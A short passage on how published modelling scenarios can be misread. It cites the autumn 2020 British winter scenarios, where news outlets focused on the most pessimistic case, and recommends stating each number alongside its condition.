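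Scenarios can also be misread. In autumn 2020, four British modelling groups produced scenarios to help plan for the winter, and many news outlets focused on the most pessimistic one. Each scenario's number should therefore appear next to the condition it depends on, so that a newspaper or minister who repeats the number can include the condition.
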